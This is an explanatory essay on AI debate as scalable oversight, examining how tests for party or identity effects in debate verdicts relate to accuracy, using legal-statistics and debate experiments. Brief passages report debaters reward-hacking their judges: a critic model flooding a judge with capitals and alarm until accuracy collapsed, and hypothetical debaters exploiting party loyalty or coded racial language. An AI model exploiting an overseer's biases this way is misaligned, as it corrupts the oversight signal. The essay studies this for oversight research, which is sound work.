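# What identity-sensitivity tests cannot establish about AI debate verdicts

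## AI debate, its judges, and tests for identity effects

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge picks the winner. This decision is the verdict. The judge can be a person or another AI system, usually one weaker than the debaters. Developers can use verdicts as a reward signal to train the debaters, or as a check on the output of a system they have already trained. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety concerned with supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

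*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way around a limit of ordinary human feedback. People can often judge work that they could not do themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a robot do a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. Human judgment fails, however, when an answer contains a flaw too subtle for the judge to find. A second AI system might point out the flaw, but its objection could also be mistaken, and so could the reply to that objection. Continuing this exchange of objections and replies produces a debate.

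### How a debate works

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. Their answers may match, though later experimenters have usually assigned them opposite sides. The debaters then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater towards whatever raises its chance of winning.

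Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and if Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. The full case for either destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debate follows only one branch, leaving out beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If both debaters are strong, that branch is still good evidence about the whole tree, because the loser would have steered the debate towards a better branch if one existed.

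There is a mathematical version of the argument. Replace the judge with a simple program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, and that outputs yes or no. Used alone on a question q, H can answer only fairly easy questions, the class that computer scientists call P. Now let Alice make a statement x and Bob a reply y before H decides. Alice wins with best play exactly when

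∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when Alice has some statement that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for all", and the range of questions that H can settle grows with it. When the number of turns can itself grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains problems that computer scientists believe to be far beyond H on its own.

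Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy and acknowledge what it leaves out. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake, so it does not cover a judge who leans towards one political party.

With real judges, the case for debate rests on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because an opponent can expose anything else. The paper treats the claim as an empirical one that may hold for only some questions and judges.

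*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that shows how a judge's verdicts can be used to train a model. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and reward hacking is the exploitation of that judge's errors. The experiment trained a language model on competition-style mathematics by having it play both sides of a debate. As Alice it writes a solution, and as Bob it writes a critique. A weaker model, which does not change during training, then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of votes for Alice and Bob's is the remainder, so six votes for Alice give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that at deployment they keep only Alice's first answer and discard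 the rest of the debate. They add that developers could also run the whole debate after training to try to catch undesirable behaviour.

### Value questions and the judge's loyalties

Mathematics suits this kind of experiment because researchers have the ground truth, meaning a right answer known independently of the debate and its judges. Many questions have no such answer. One example is a hypothetical debate about whether a state should make it a crime for protesters to block a highway. Parts of it are factual, such as how often blockades delay ambulances and whether criminal penalties deter anyone. But two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much disruption the public should tolerate for the sake of protest. This makes it a value question, one whose answer depends partly on what is good, fair or important.

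Value questions are close to the centre of the proposal. Developers who have ground truth can train on it directly and have little need for debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore name subjective value judgments and trade-offs among the tasks that most need methods like debate. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, start from the aim of building AI systems that reliably do what people want, which means asking people a very large number of questions about what is better or worse. The answers mix facts and values that nobody can cleanly separate. They can also depend on wording. OpenAI's announcement of the paper (2019) mentions that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can change when the question includes the word "morally".

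Irving and Askell note that researchers would like to use debate where there is no other source of truth, but without one they cannot measure whether debate produced the correct answer. Irving and Askell recommend starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judge does not, and working up towards value-laden ones. It is uncertain how much of what is learned from the first kind of question carries over to the second. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a reader could accept debate for telling pictures of cats from dogs and stay sceptical about complex moral questions, where the judge may start from a mistaken moral sentiment and refuse to change it.

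The central claim is also harder to apply here. If a debater invents a figure for ambulance delays, the opponent can expose the lie. But arguing that free movement matters more than protest is not a lie in that sense, and the opponent has no record to produce against it. The judge has to weigh the two, and people's loyalties can easily influence how they do so.

Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion belief bias. Irving and colleagues list it first among their reasons to worry about debate: if one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, perhaps nothing the other says will help. Irving and Askell add in-group bias, the habit of favouring one's own side. They describe debate as an amplifier that could make verdicts fairer if a biased judge is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias, but worse if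 the judge enjoys having it confirmed. They suspect that a threshold of judging ability separates these outcomes, but they call this only an intuition and say they do not know which side of it people fall on.

A debater can learn to exploit a judge's political bias without having political aims of its own. Suppose that in a set-up like Kenton and colleagues', mentioning a party in passing won one extra vote in eight. The debater would gain an extra 0.125 of reward each time, whatever the merits of its case, and training would make such mentions more common. Irving and Askell imagined a subtler case, in which a system learns to phrase policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing that way.

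There is evidence that debaters can exploit a judge's weaknesses, but not that they exploit party loyalty in particular. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that Bob's critiques pointed out real mistakes but were also full of bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge recognise a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a word limit, Bob hacked the judge, a language model marking mathematics, and accuracy collapsed. People have similar weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding, taken together, moved human verdicts towards whichever side used them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) defines judge hacking as exploiting a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases. Party loyalty would be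 an obvious thing to exploit. Adding more judges would not necessarily help, because only random mistakes tend to cancel out over many verdicts. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* is concerned with systematic errors, which come from judges' priors and moral blind spots, among other things.

### Six ways to look for an identity effect

An identity cue is a word, label or detail that signals a political, moral or social group. An identity effect is a difference in verdicts that correlates with such a cue or with the identity of the judge. An identity-sensitivity test is any test for such an effect. The highway debate can illustrate the main forms of these tests. Suppose the transcript attributes the bill to a Republican senator and uses a blockade by climate activists as its running example.

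A researcher can change only the party label, making the senator a Democrat, and have the debate judged again. The researcher can also remove the identity cues, so that the text refers only to "a senator" and "a group of protesters". With a simulated judge, meaning a language model told to judge as a person with a given background and beliefs, the researcher can change the judge's described identity from lifelong Republican to lifelong Democrat and keep the transcript the same. Another test mirrors the question by applying the same principle against the other camp, for instance by replacing the climate activists with truckers who block the highway over fuel taxes. The researcher can also give the same transcript to Republicans and Democrats and count how often each group sides with the bill. Finally, the researcher can compare the judges' verdicts straight after reading with their verdicts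 after more time, information and argument.

These designs differ in how much the researcher controls. Researchers who edit a label or a persona decide exactly which words change. But they cannot assign people to parties, so when they compare Republicans with Democrats, they also compare whatever else goes with party, such as age, region and choice of news.

Research on debate already includes tests similar to several of these, though most concern belief rather than party. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had human judges with differing prior beliefs assess claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues grouped judges by whether they began with a true or a false belief about a topic, and recorded each judge's answer before and after the debate. An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing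 in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), used subjective questions and a language model judge, whose prior beliefs played a significant role in the results.

### The résumé proposal

The idea behind these tests predates all of the experiments. In 2018, Irving and colleagues suggested that researchers pick a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias, and see how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. One of their sample debate questions was whether to interview a job applicant named Eve, given a résumé and links to past work.

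Irving and Askell turned this into a specific proposal a year later. They took a well-known field experiment in which employers responded differently to otherwise identical résumés under White-sounding and African American-sounding names, and reframed it as asking a judge directly whether to call an applicant back. They then asked what would happen if a few steps of debate came before the decision. A debater who argued against a candidate because of the name, or something the name implied, might seem plainly racist, which could deter at least some judges from discriminating. They noted that debate judges would unavoidably know they were in an experiment, while the employers in the original study did not.

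The proposal is clever because it requires so little knowledge. Nobody can say for certain whether a particular applicant deserves a call, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Irving and Askell call this a "partial" source of truth. Researchers can use it to check a pair of verdicts even when they cannot tell whether either verdict is correct on its own. This makes it attractive for value questions, since nobody has the answer to the highway question either, but many people would say that it should not depend on the senator's party.

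Four difficulties limit this approach. The most basic is that there is no answer key for the highway verdicts, so a researcher can measure their consistency but not their accuracy.

One could replace the answer key with another standard, such as the verdict judges would reach after long, well-informed reflection, an ideal philosophers call reflective equilibrium. That standard may share the bias of the verdict it is supposed to check, because people keep their loyalties when they reflect, and Irving and Askell expect disagreements between individuals and between cultures to persist even in reflective equilibrium.

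Sample size is a more mundane problem. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a very capable system through debate would take tens of thousands of people. Carro and colleagues deliberately kept their panels to no more than seven judges because supervision has to stay efficient. A panel that small can easily miss a real identity effect, so a debate procedure does not pass just because no significant effect was found. Passing requires evidence that any identity effect is smaller than a margin stated in advance, which takes many verdicts.

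The last difficulty is that an identity-sensitivity test cannot show whether a verdict is correct, even with unlimited judges and a perfectly clean experiment. If the verdict on the highway bill flips when the researcher changes the senator's party, the researcher has found an identity effect but still doesn't know which verdict to keep. A judge whose verdict never changes may also be wrong every time.

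## Why an identity effect and a wrong verdict are different things

A verdict can be right or wrong whether or not it depends on identity, and all four combinations occur. They are easiest to see on a question with a right answer, such as whether last year's blockades in the highway debate delayed ambulances by more than ten minutes on average. Suppose that dispatch records, which the judge never sees, show that they did. The right verdict is then yes, which is also the answer the bill's sponsor gives.

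| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Identity effect | A judge who trusts only Democrats answers yes when the transcript calls the sponsor a Democrat. | The same judge answers no when the transcript calls the sponsor a Republican. |
| No identity effect | A judge works through the delay figures and answers yes under either label. | A judge believes an invented figure that the other debater failed to challenge, and answers no under either label. |

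The judge who trusts only Democrats is right once and wrong once, as always happens when a label flips the verdict on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. A judge who gives the same verdict both times is either right both times or wrong both times.

A whole panel can also be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a panel judges 100 factual debates, and its members always choose the debater who cites more statistics. That debater has the wrong answer in 90 of the debates. Republicans and Democrats on the panel never disagree, and changing a label never changes their choice, so the panel passes an identity-sensitivity test however narrow the margin, even though most of its verdicts are wrong.

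Real AI judges have shown a milder form of this. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed. Some edits changed only the style or layout of a claim, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others changed what the claim asserted, for instance by deleting a "may", so the verdict should have changed. With every judge set to ignore at least 90% of the stylistic edits, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of those edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the substantive ones. The paper also proves that a judge's score on one kind of edit puts no limit on its score on the other. An identity-sensitivity test uses only edits that should make no difference, so a judge that never changed its verdict would pass.

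A panel can also fail an identity-sensitivity test and still be more accurate than one that passes. Suppose a panel made up of two equal-sized camps judges 100 debates about emergency services. One camp is right 50% of the time. The other is right 80% of the time, because many of its members live in the countryside and know how long an ambulance takes to arrive. A researcher who compares the camps debate by debate will find a large identity effect. Yet the panel as a whole is right 65% of the time, while a panel with both camps at 50% might show no identity effect at all. Anyone who chose between the two panels by the identity-sensitivity test alone would pick the less accurate one. To avoid that mistake, they would need to measure each camp's accuracy, which requires ground truth.

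### What a gap between camps implies about error

If every debate has exactly one right answer, an identity effect does imply something about error. Suppose two equal-sized camps, A and B, judge the same debates. For debate i, let aᵢ be the share of camp A that chooses the first side, and bᵢ the share of camp B that does. Let rᵢ be 1 if the first side is right and 0 if the second side is. Then |aᵢ − rᵢ| is the share of camp A that gets the debate wrong. For example, if the first side is right and 70% of camp A choose it, the camp's error is |0.7 − 1| = 0.3.

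The triangle inequality is the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Here the detour from aᵢ to bᵢ goes through the right answer:

|aᵢ − bᵢ| ≤ |aᵢ − rᵢ| + |bᵢ − rᵢ|.

The right-hand side adds the two camps' errors on debate i, so it is twice their average. Averaging over all the debates gives

average error ≥ ½ × average of |aᵢ − bᵢ| ≥ ½ × |a − b|,

where a and b are the camps' overall rates of choosing the first side. The last step holds because gaps in opposite directions can cancel in the overall rates, which makes the overall gap smaller but never larger.

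Rates of 70% and 50% therefore imply an average error of at least 10%. Suppose there are ten debates, and camp A unanimously chooses the first side in seven of them, while camp B unanimously chooses it in five of those seven. The camps disagree on two debates, and in each of those one camp is wrong. That makes at least two wrong answers out of twenty, or 10%. Either camp may have made both mistakes, or each may have made one, and we can't tell which from the rates. If both camps choose the first side 60% of the time, the same formula gives a minimum average error of zero.

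The gap also sets an upper limit on the average error, though it is seldom much use. If every right answer were reversed, each wrong verdict would become right and each right one wrong, so an average error of E would become 1 − E. The lower limit of half the gap applies to the reversed answers too, so E can be at most 1 minus half the gap. Rates of 70% and 50% are compatible with any average error from 10% to 90%, and rates of 60% and 60% with anything from zero to 100%. A gap between the camps therefore rules out a near-perfect panel and, by the same amount, one that is almost always wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, starts from the similar observation that two experts who disagree cannot both be fully correct, but complete agreement between them rules out nothing.

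Legal scholars faced this problem well before anyone tried AI debate. Judges given comparable cases often decide them at very different rates, and critics disagree about what the right decisions would have been. In *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*, Fischman (2014) separated how often two judges would disagree from how often they are wrong, and worked out what we can infer about each from decision rates alone. If every case has one right answer and the judges have equal caseloads, the lowest possible error rate is the average distance between each judge's rate and the median judge's rate. If the judges form two equal camps, each with its own rate, this minimum is half the gap between the two rates.

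A conference draft of Fischman's article applies the method to 2,593 asylum claims by Chinese applicants in New York's immigration court in 2003. Among judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted asylum in 2% of their cases and another in 89%. If each claim had a single right answer, the court got at least 20% of them wrong. This minimum can be calculated without reading any case files, but it is this high only because the judges differed so much.

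Fischman also describes an imaginary court in which two judges decide every case wrongly and in the same way. A third judge, who is always right, then joins them. If the three share the cases equally, the error rate falls from 100% to two thirds. But a reformer who looked only at disagreement would think the court had got worse, because the chance that two randomly chosen judges would disagree about a case rises from zero to two thirds.

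The limits assume the researcher knows the true rates. Fischman warns that small samples exaggerate gaps, because even judges with the same underlying rates will almost always differ a little over a few cases. Treating such a gap as real would overstate the minimum error.

### How averages hide effects

Two camps can choose the first side equally often overall and still treat the debates differently. Suppose that half the debates concern blockades by climate activists and half concern blockades by truckers, and that the first side always argues for criminal penalties. Republican judges choose the first side in 80% of the climate debates and 40% of the trucker debates. Democratic judges do the reverse, 40% and 80%. Both camps average 60%, so a comparison of overall rates shows no identity effect and implies a minimum error rate of zero. But within each half, the camps differ by 40 points.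 If every debate has a right answer, at least 20% of the verdicts are wrong in each half, and therefore overall.

A researcher can find this gap by splitting the debates by topic or by changing what counts as a positive verdict. If the researcher counts verdicts that favour the political right, meaning penalties for activists and no penalties for truckers, Republican judges give them 70% of the time and Democratic judges 30%. This recoding makes the gap visible in the averages without changing any verdicts. Fischman suggests similar recoding for employment discrimination cases, since the judges least inclined to help ordinary plaintiffs may be the most sympathetic to claims of reverse discrimination.

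Comparing overall rates could also miss the accuracy gap in the emergency-services panel. Suppose the first side is right in half of those debates, and each camp is equally accurate whichever side is right. The more accurate camp then chooses the first side in 80% of the debates where that side is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, which averages 50%. The coin-flipping camp also chooses the first side 50% of the time, although its accuracy is 30 points lower.

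Votes on the same cases carry much more information than overall rates. In the US Supreme Court's 2000 to 2009 terms, according to Fischman's draft, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29% of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62%. Those rates are consistent with disagreement in anywhere from 33% to 91% of cases, and the individual votes show that they disagreed in 41%. If every case had one right answer, the two justices' average error rate would be at least 16.5% based on the overall rates, and at least 20.5% based on the case-by-case votes. Unlike researchers who study asylum courts, those who study debate can give the same transcript to as many judges as they like.

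Software that makes decisions about people raises the same difficulty. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, imagine a bank's loan program with applicants of two races, green and purple. If the program approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings, the approval rates match even though the program applies different rules to each group. Galhotra and colleagues therefore change one trait at a time, keep the rest of the application the same, and count how often the decision changes, so that favouring one group on one application can't cancel out favouring the other group on the next.

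Editing the label in a debate serves the same purpose, provided that the researcher compares each judge's verdicts before averaging. Relabeling the Republican senator as a Democrat may win over some Democratic judges and put off an equal number of Republican ones. The panel's total would stay at 60% even though the label had changed many judges' verdicts.

### When both judges can be right

The derivation of the minimum error used the same rᵢ for both camps, which may not be valid on a value question. If two judges who weigh free movement and protest differently can both be right, their disagreement is not evidence of error.

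The formula can allow for this. Let d be the share of debates in which the right answer for camp A differs from the right answer for camp B. The detour from aᵢ to bᵢ now passes through two right answers, and the distance between them can account for part of the gap. What remains is

average error ≥ ½ × (|a − b| − d),

or zero if that is negative. With rates of 70% and 50%, the minimum error is 10% if d is zero, 5% if d is a tenth, and nothing if d is a fifth. The verdicts alone do not reveal d, so someone has to assume it.

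Fischman's draft addresses this problem explicitly for courts. Fischman calls a case indeterminate when the law does not require one particular result, and calculates the minimum error for every possible share of such cases. If a fifth of the asylum claims were indeterminate, the minimum error would fall from 20% to 10%. It would reach zero only if at least 84% of the claims were indeterminate. People with very different theories of law can accept this calculation and still disagree about what share of cases is indeterminate.

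Corrada-Emmanuel describes a similar problem with AI judges. Two graders, GPT-4 and the people who created the dataset, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and marked each pair as a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel showed from the totals alone that no answer key could make both graders more than 46% correct on all three outcomes. Either at least one grader did badly or the test has no answer key, and the totals are not enough to tell which.

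Disagreement of this kind also occurs outside politics. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists could not agree reliably on whether AI replies were therapeutically appropriate, and attributes this to different clinical philosophies. Treating every split between them as a mistake by one of them would overstate their error rate.

### Testing without an answer key

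Software engineers have a well-developed method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to work out. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed running a program several times and checking whether the outputs are consistent with each other. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large network the answer is hard to check directly, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A program that gives two different distances has a fault. Segura, Towey and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic testing*, count among the method's main strengths that a tester can know a program is faulty without knowing whether a given output is correct.

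Satisfying a relation proves much less than violating one. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) illustrates the method with the rule that sin(x) must equal sin(π − x). A program that always returned zero, or always returned twice the correct sine, would satisfy this rule. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) cautions that a program with no violations may still have faults.

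A faulty program can also produce a correct output. Chen, Cheung and Yiu describe a search program that skips an entry whenever it moves to the upper part of a list. Given the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place but fails on 18 and 40. Similarly, the judge who trusts only Democrats happens to be right about the ambulances when the sponsor is a Democrat.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied the approach to AI decisions that people cannot easily grade. In one experiment, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. At least one decision in each pair is wrong, but the check does not show which. They also write that "finding nothing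 does not mean an absence of bugs".

They also asked a model the same forecasting question four times in identical words. Its answers sometimes varied, though this accounted for less than a fifth of the large inconsistencies they had found between paraphrases. A label experiment needs the same control, or researchers will mistake chance variation for an identity effect. When they prompted GPT-4 to give consistent forecasts for a question and its negation, large violations of that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but large violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Similarly, a judge that has learned to ignore party labels may still respond to other identity cues, or even respond to them more than before.

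Consistency can nonetheless be a sign of accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), forecasters' consistency correlated strongly with their Brier scores, which measure how far predicted probabilities were from what happened. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a method for producing consistent forecasts also improved the Brier score by about 9% on questions whose outcomes were known. So a forecaster that passes such checks deserves somewhat more trust, even on questions that won't resolve for years. But researchers could establish the correlation only because they could eventually compare the forecasts with what happened, and no event will allow that comparison for the highway bill. The correlation also varies by field. Fluri and colleagues found that stronger chess programs were not necessarily more consistent.

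The comparison with software fails because the relation tested in debate is open to dispute. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (2024) defines the relations as necessary properties, which testers usually take from the program's specification. Nobody disputes, for example, that a two-way route is equally long in both directions. The corresponding rule for debate, that the right verdict stays the same when identity changes, is a claim about what counts as a good verdict. This claim is plausible for a senator's party, although a party label can carry information about a bill, but it is much weaker for the identity of the judge.

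Judges' experience and values weaken the inference from an identity effect to a wrong verdict in different ways. If rural judges know more about ambulances than urban ones, the question still has one right answer, so a disagreement means that somebody is wrong. But the error may come from what the urban judges don't know, in which case a developer who made the verdicts match by suppressing the rural judges' knowledge would make the panel less accurate. If the judges differ in values, a difference in their verdicts need not indicate any error. Galhotra and colleagues make a similar allowance for software, where discrimination in their sense is "not necessarily bad", since a program that identifies cats should treat cats and dogs differently. Someone has to decide beforehand which differences the program should ignore, and in a debate about protest, it would be awkward to include the judges'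 views on protest.

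## Debate experiments where the right answer is known

On a factual question, researchers can record what the judges believe, show them a debate and check their verdicts against the correct answer. They don't have to decide in advance whether a difference between camps counts as error. Most early debate experiments did not look at prior beliefs. In several that Carro and colleagues review, judges answered questions about a text that only the debaters could read. People rarely have strong convictions about a text they haven't read, so we can learn little from those experiments about judges with strong convictions.

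### Equal accuracy in opposed camps

The COVID-19 experiment in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closest to a comparison between political camps. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with skeptical ones. They selected 121 claims from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles. These claims can be much narrower than the beliefs that divide the camps. One is that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

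In a debate session, the judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could put questions to either one. Afterwards the judge answered again. In the comparison sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. This set-up is known as consultancy. The study collected 448 sessions of each kind, with these results:

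| Judges' beliefs | Accuracy before debate | After debate | Accuracy before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

After debate, accuracy rose by about 7 points among both mainstream and skeptical judges, leaving the two groups 2.1 points apart. But mainstream judges were still wrong in 28.9% of sessions and skeptical judges in 31%. If the two groups' verdicts had also differed by only 2.1 points, that gap would have implied an average error of at least about 1%, far below the actual error of about 30% measured against the answer key.

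Debate did not bring the camps together either, since they were only 2.2 points apart beforehand. Rahman and colleagues suggest that debate may equalize performance, because the camps ended up 8.4 points apart after hearing a single adviser, but the difference between the two formats is not statistically significant. The camps probably started so close because the claims were so specific that someone could be right that masks work in general and still misjudge a claim about cloth masks.

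The near-tie also would not count as a pass. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a correct verdict after debate were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for skeptical ones, with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 1.71. If skeptical judges are right 69% of the time, that interval puts mainstream judges' accuracy between roughly 61% and 79%. This range is too wide to conclude that the camps were equally accurate, if a researcher had set a margin of five points in advance.

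Equal accuracy, like equal overall rates, can hide a large identity effect, because the camps could be wrong about different claims. If both camps judged the same claims and each voted as a block, then with error rates of 28.9% and 31% they could disagree about anywhere from 2.1% to 59.9% of the claims.

The researchers sorted people into these belief camps by their views on COVID-19, not by party, and recorded separately whether they were conservative, liberal or moderate. Their model of accuracy after debate adjusts for where the judges live and how familiar they are with language models, but not for their politics, so it does not estimate how Republicans and Democrats would differ.

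The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* published at the NeurIPS conference adds claims about climate change to those about COVID-19. Across both subjects, human judges were 4 to 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For COVID-19, it repeats the earlier paper's results, in which debate had an advantage of 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among skeptical ones. The abstract presents the 4.7 points as evidence that debate helps skeptical judges, but the earlier paper gives a p-value of 0.2 for that difference. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the two formats worked equally well for skeptics.

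### Correcting judges who start out wrong

An average gain of 7 points can hide many changes in both directions. Among mainstream judges, debate turned a right answer into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions and a wrong answer into a right one in about 15.5%. In another 20%, the judge was wrong both before and after the debate, so debate corrected a little over two fifths of the judges' initial mistakes.

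The single adviser did more damage. When it argued for a false answer, mainstream judges who had started with the true answer kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptical judges. Skeptical judges were also slightly less willing to switch when they were wrong and the adviser was right, doing so in 72.1% of those sessions compared with 77.5% for mainstream judges. Skeptics seem to have been harder to persuade in general, which helped them most when the adviser was wrong.

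Debate also corrected fewer of the wrong answers that judges had been confident about at the start. It corrected 61.5% of those given with low confidence, 50% of those given with moderate confidence, and 33.3% of those given with high confidence. Carro and colleagues likewise found that judges who began with lower confidence benefited more. These results give less reason to hope that debate will overcome party loyalty, because many people are very confident in their political opinions.

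Carro and colleagues designed their experiment to include judges who started with mistaken beliefs. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). For each one, they wrote a true general statement and a false one. They called judges who believed the true statement "grounded" and judges who believed the false one "erroneous", and aimed for about half of each so that a panel wouldn't look accurate merely because most of its members already held the true belief.

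The debates concerned narrower statements, again in pairs, one true and one false. The researchers wrote these so that believing the general mistake would make the specific one more tempting. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed is likely to accept that US policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research into them. In fact, the policy constrained an existing market. The judge chose between the two narrow statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each judge saw only one debate, so earlier debates could not affect the verdict.

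In the debate group, human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In a separate group that heard from a single adviser, accuracy did not change meaningfully (51.25% to 48.75%). Debate did help people who could easily have been misled, but the 16-point gain is less impressive than it sounds. The judges started below 50% on questions with two possible answers, so more than half of the gain only brought them up to chance. They also started ten points below the single-adviser group, so part of the rise may have been a recovery from unlucky first guesses.

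The sample was probably small as well. The study had 507 human participants, spread over five experiments. Accuracies of 41.3% and 57.6% match 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 judges. If there were 92 judges, the net gain was 15 correct answers, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested simpler ways to help people check an AI system's answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Here the relevant belief was about the AI system, which participants knew was usually but not always correct. In the first of two studies, 192 people worked on questions that an early version of GPT-4 answered with 75% accuracy. Half of them read the model's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it freely, and the others went straight to the conversation.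 The arguments included no rebuttals, so this was not a full debate. Reading both sides gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong.

In the second study, participants researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues also argue that an oversight method has to be more accurate than trusting the model, which is a demanding standard when the model is right 75% of the time. Neither group of COVID-19 judges would have met it, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because the questions were different.

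### Separating influence from correctness

If judges become less accurate when one debater uses more jargon, the jargon may have misled them. But the same jargon from the other debater might have made them more accurate, by leading them to the right answer for a bad reason. A researcher who tests only one of these arrangements will mistake an effect on which debater judges favour for an effect on accuracy.

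Liu and colleagues avoided this by giving each device to both sides. They took four detective stories with known culprits and generated debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had most often thought guilty. Over six turns, the two sides set out the facts, made their accusations and rebutted each other. The debaters could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

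The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four devices: an early framing meant to anchor the judge, a logical fallacy, jargon or extra length. Each story had one ordinary debate plus two versions of each device on each side, making 17 debates per story and 68 in all. Each of the 369 participants included in the analysis judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit.

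To measure the pull, call the debaters A and B. The study modelled the chance that a judge would choose A as σ(α + βX), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α sets how often judges choose A in an ordinary debate. X is 1 if A uses the device, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, so β is the strength of the pull. The shift is then

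Δ = ½ [σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)],

or half the difference between A's chance of winning when A uses the device and A's chance when B does. Across all four devices, Δ was 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a device from one debater to the other would therefore change A's chance of winning by about 17 points. No single device had a statistically significant effect on its own.

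Suppose that 60% of judges name the culprit in ordinary debates. A shift of this size would raise that to about 69% when the device is on the true side and lower it to about 51% when it is on the false side. An experimenter who tested only the true side would conclude that jargon and padding improve judgment. If the experimenter tested both sides but looked only at overall accuracy, the average would still be 60%, and the devices would seem to do nothing even though they had changed the outcome in both directions.

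Researchers can do some of this without an answer key. They could lengthen the case for the highway bill, then lengthen the case against it, and measure how much the verdicts shifted toward the longer speech. This would show any influence on the judge, but not whether it led to mistakes, because nobody could say which side was right. It might not even be clear that the influence was improper. Liu and colleagues lengthened a speech by adding a supporting reason, and it is not obviously foolish for a judge to be moved by an additional reason. In the detective stories, the researchers can at least say when that reason helped to convict an innocent suspect.

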